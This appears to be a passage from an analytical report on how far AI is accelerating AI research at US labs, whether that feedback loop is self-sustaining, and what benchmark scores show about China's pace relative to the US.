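METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

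By the companies' own measures, AI does a great deal of the work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May. Anthropic also compared AI with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

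As mentioned earlier, Anthropic reported in September that AI did 26% of its AI research and development under only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation on a scale that ends with fully autonomous work.

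No category reached the top of the scale, although AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working simultaneously on research and engineering at Anthropic.

Changes in the 26% figure over time are useful, but the figure itself is hard to interpret because Claude graded its own contribution and the figure measures the share of tasks rather than the resulting progress. If AI has taken over the easiest quarter of the work, the remaining tasks may limit overall progress. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

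A chart from OpenAI's September report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model quickly led to more AI labor in research. The feedback loop also requires that labor to improve the next model, and the chart doesn't show how much it did.

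### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

A researcher who codes ten times as fast still has to decide what to test, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If coding used to take half of the working day and nothing else changes, the same work now takes 55% of the time. The researcher is then 1.8 times as productive, and would be only twice as productive even if coding took no time.

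The effect shrinks further for two reasons. First, research needs experiments as well as labor, and faster researchers do not get more chips to run them on. Second, software is only one source of AI progress. Another is training compute, and faster researchers do not make it grow faster. The table assumes that labor and experiments matter equally for software progress (so the pace grows with the square root of labor) and that software used to supply half of all progress.

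| Change | Research labor | Software progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 10 times as fast, other work unchanged | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Coding instant, other work unchanged | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| All research work 4 times as fast | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| All research work 9 times as fast | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| All research work 12 times as fast | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

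Cotra uses the same reasoning in reverse to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made research labor roughly four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. A tenfold boost in this sense is like giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

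In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

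The eightfold growth in code is also ambiguous. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the output of code only up to a limit. If engineers spent half the day coding, that limit would be twofold. Anthropic is far above that, so AI has either sped up the other work as well or led engineers to write code they would once have skipped. Some of that extra code may still be valuable. One researcher told METR that people used to avoid experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas.

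AI is therefore probably the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but the main evidence for this is METR's reading of redacted data. The figures for code and automated tasks alone would also fit a much smaller effect.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

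loop strength = returns to research effort × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5

The last factor means the model's score rises 6.5 points when software efficiency grows 2.7-fold (one log point). The loop sustains itself if the product of the factors is above 1. If returns to research effort (*r*) are 1, each index point has to add about 15% to research effort, the threshold mentioned earlier.

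The 9% estimate for recent models comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave engineers little measurable benefit, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in 2026. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point.

At 9%, the loop strength is about 0.6. A first round of software gains leads to a second round 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on. Together, the rounds add up to about 2.4 times the first. A loop well below the threshold can therefore produce a doubling of progress like the one METR found, so the doubling does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

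The October survey does not clearly change this result. Staff reported a fourfold speed-up with Claude Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161, and a twelvefold speed-up with the best internal model in October. If the internal model was about as strong as Claude Fable 5.2, the speed-up tripled over 13 points, which is again growth of 9% per point. Both surveys probably overstate the speed-up, and they measure how fast people work, which is only part of research effort.

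The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If *r* were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, each point would have to add only 8% to research effort, so the estimated 9% would be enough. If *r* were 0.83, the chess estimate, each point would have to add almost 19%. So nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold US companies are on, though most of the likely errors in the 9% estimate make it too high.

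Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cunningham and colleagues offer a reason for caution that would not yet be visible in the data. AI may help most with the parts of research where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. Code that already uses half of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would then come in a "growth spurt" that ends when the gains in these parts run out, unless AI has started to speed up the other parts by then.

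### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers also want to automate their research, but have said much less about their results. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said there was already a practical path to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). There is no known Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's 26% figure or to METR's assessment, and some of the automated research in China has relied on Claude.

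Public scores are a more direct test of whether Chinese developers are now improving more slowly than US ones. The best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose by 8.5 points in the year to January 2026 and by 9.1 points in the following six months. The rate of Chinese progress therefore roughly doubled, at about the same time as Anthropic's did.

Chinese developers went from 148.2 to 157.3 points in less than six months, while the same climb took almost eight months on the US trend. If the US lead were compounding, Chinese developers would have taken longer than the US did. The US lead was therefore not compounding up to July 2026. Learning from US models may explain much of the Chinese developers' speed, but it still shortened the lead.

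The evidence since July is thinner. The US frontier moved well above its trend, while the newest Chinese models had mixed results. The lead, measured in months, may have started to grow during the autumn, but this period is too short to distinguish a change in China's pace from an ordinary wait between releases.

### Explanations for the wider gap

祁 attributes the wider gap of late 2026 to a combination of causes, including less compute, restricted access to US models and automated research in the United States. Release timing and the revision of the Artificial Analysis index may also have contributed, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

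| Explanation | What to expect if it is a major cause |
|---|---|
| Revised index | The gap widens on the new tests but not on indexes that kept their method |
| Release timing | The gap shrinks abruptly when the next Chinese flagship comes out |
| Less compute | Chinese models fall behind most in skills that need long reinforcement learning |
| Restricted access to US models | Chinese companies that relied most on distillation slow down most, starting with models trained after the restrictions |
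| Automated research | US software efficiency grows faster than staff and compute can explain, and Chinese developers take longer to climb between the same levels |

Revising the index clearly affected the ranking, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell eight points even though the model hadn't changed. The revision cannot explain the US record on Epoch AI's index, which is a separate measure. Release timing matters too, since Claude Fable 5.2 came out less than three weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no Chinese company had responded with a new model by early December.

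China was already short of chips in the first half of 2026, when the US lead was shrinking, so the shortage alone does not explain the reversal. It could have become more important since then. 祁 argues that training an AI agent takes many attempts at tasks in real or simulated software environments, which use more and more compute. Better model designs can reduce the compute needed for the initial training run without eliminating the compute needed for these attempts. The US restrictions on renting chips abroad began only in November, too late to have affected the models in the autumn rankings.

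Restrictions on access to US models probably had little effect by then either. Chinese companies were still collecting large numbers of Claude's answers in July, and a training run takes about three months. If Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation much harder, most of the effect should appear in Chinese models released from early 2027.

Automated research is the best explanation for the faster US progress, given METR's findings about compute and AI's contribution. But it does not explain why Chinese developers would fail to speed up in the same way a few months later, unless they lack something the US companies have, such as enough chips to run as many agents. The automation and compute explanations therefore overlap. A chip shortage that mattered little when people did the research could matter more as AI takes over more of it.

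The rankings changed abruptly mostly because of the revised index and the timing of releases, and AI is probably a large part of why the US frontier is advancing faster. Neither is yet good evidence that the US lead, measured in months, is growing.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Separating the effect of automated research from that of compute requires data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the growth of software efficiency and on how research spending is divided between staff, experiments and the chips that run AI researchers. They found no data on spending for those chips. Anthropic showed METR some of the missing data, but METR's list of redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

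A company could also measure the gain per index point directly by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams, keeping the other teams on the old one, and comparing their results. This would be much more reliable than asking staff how fast they think they are working.

Analysts lack even the basic information they would need about Chinese companies: when each internal model became available to researchers, how much of the research AI does, and how many chips it runs on. Anthropic gave METR the availability dates for its own models, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

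Public scores still allow a simple test. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, about five months after the US trend passed its score around February 10. A US model reached 174 on November 9, nine months after the trend passed Kimi K3's score. If Chinese developers also need nine months to get from Kimi K3's score to 174, one of their models will reach it in mid-April 2027, and the lead will still be about five months. A much later date would mean that the lead in months had grown, and an earlier date would mean that it had shrunk. Analysts would then have to check whether the Chinese model had learned from US models, because that kind of progress depends on continued access to them.
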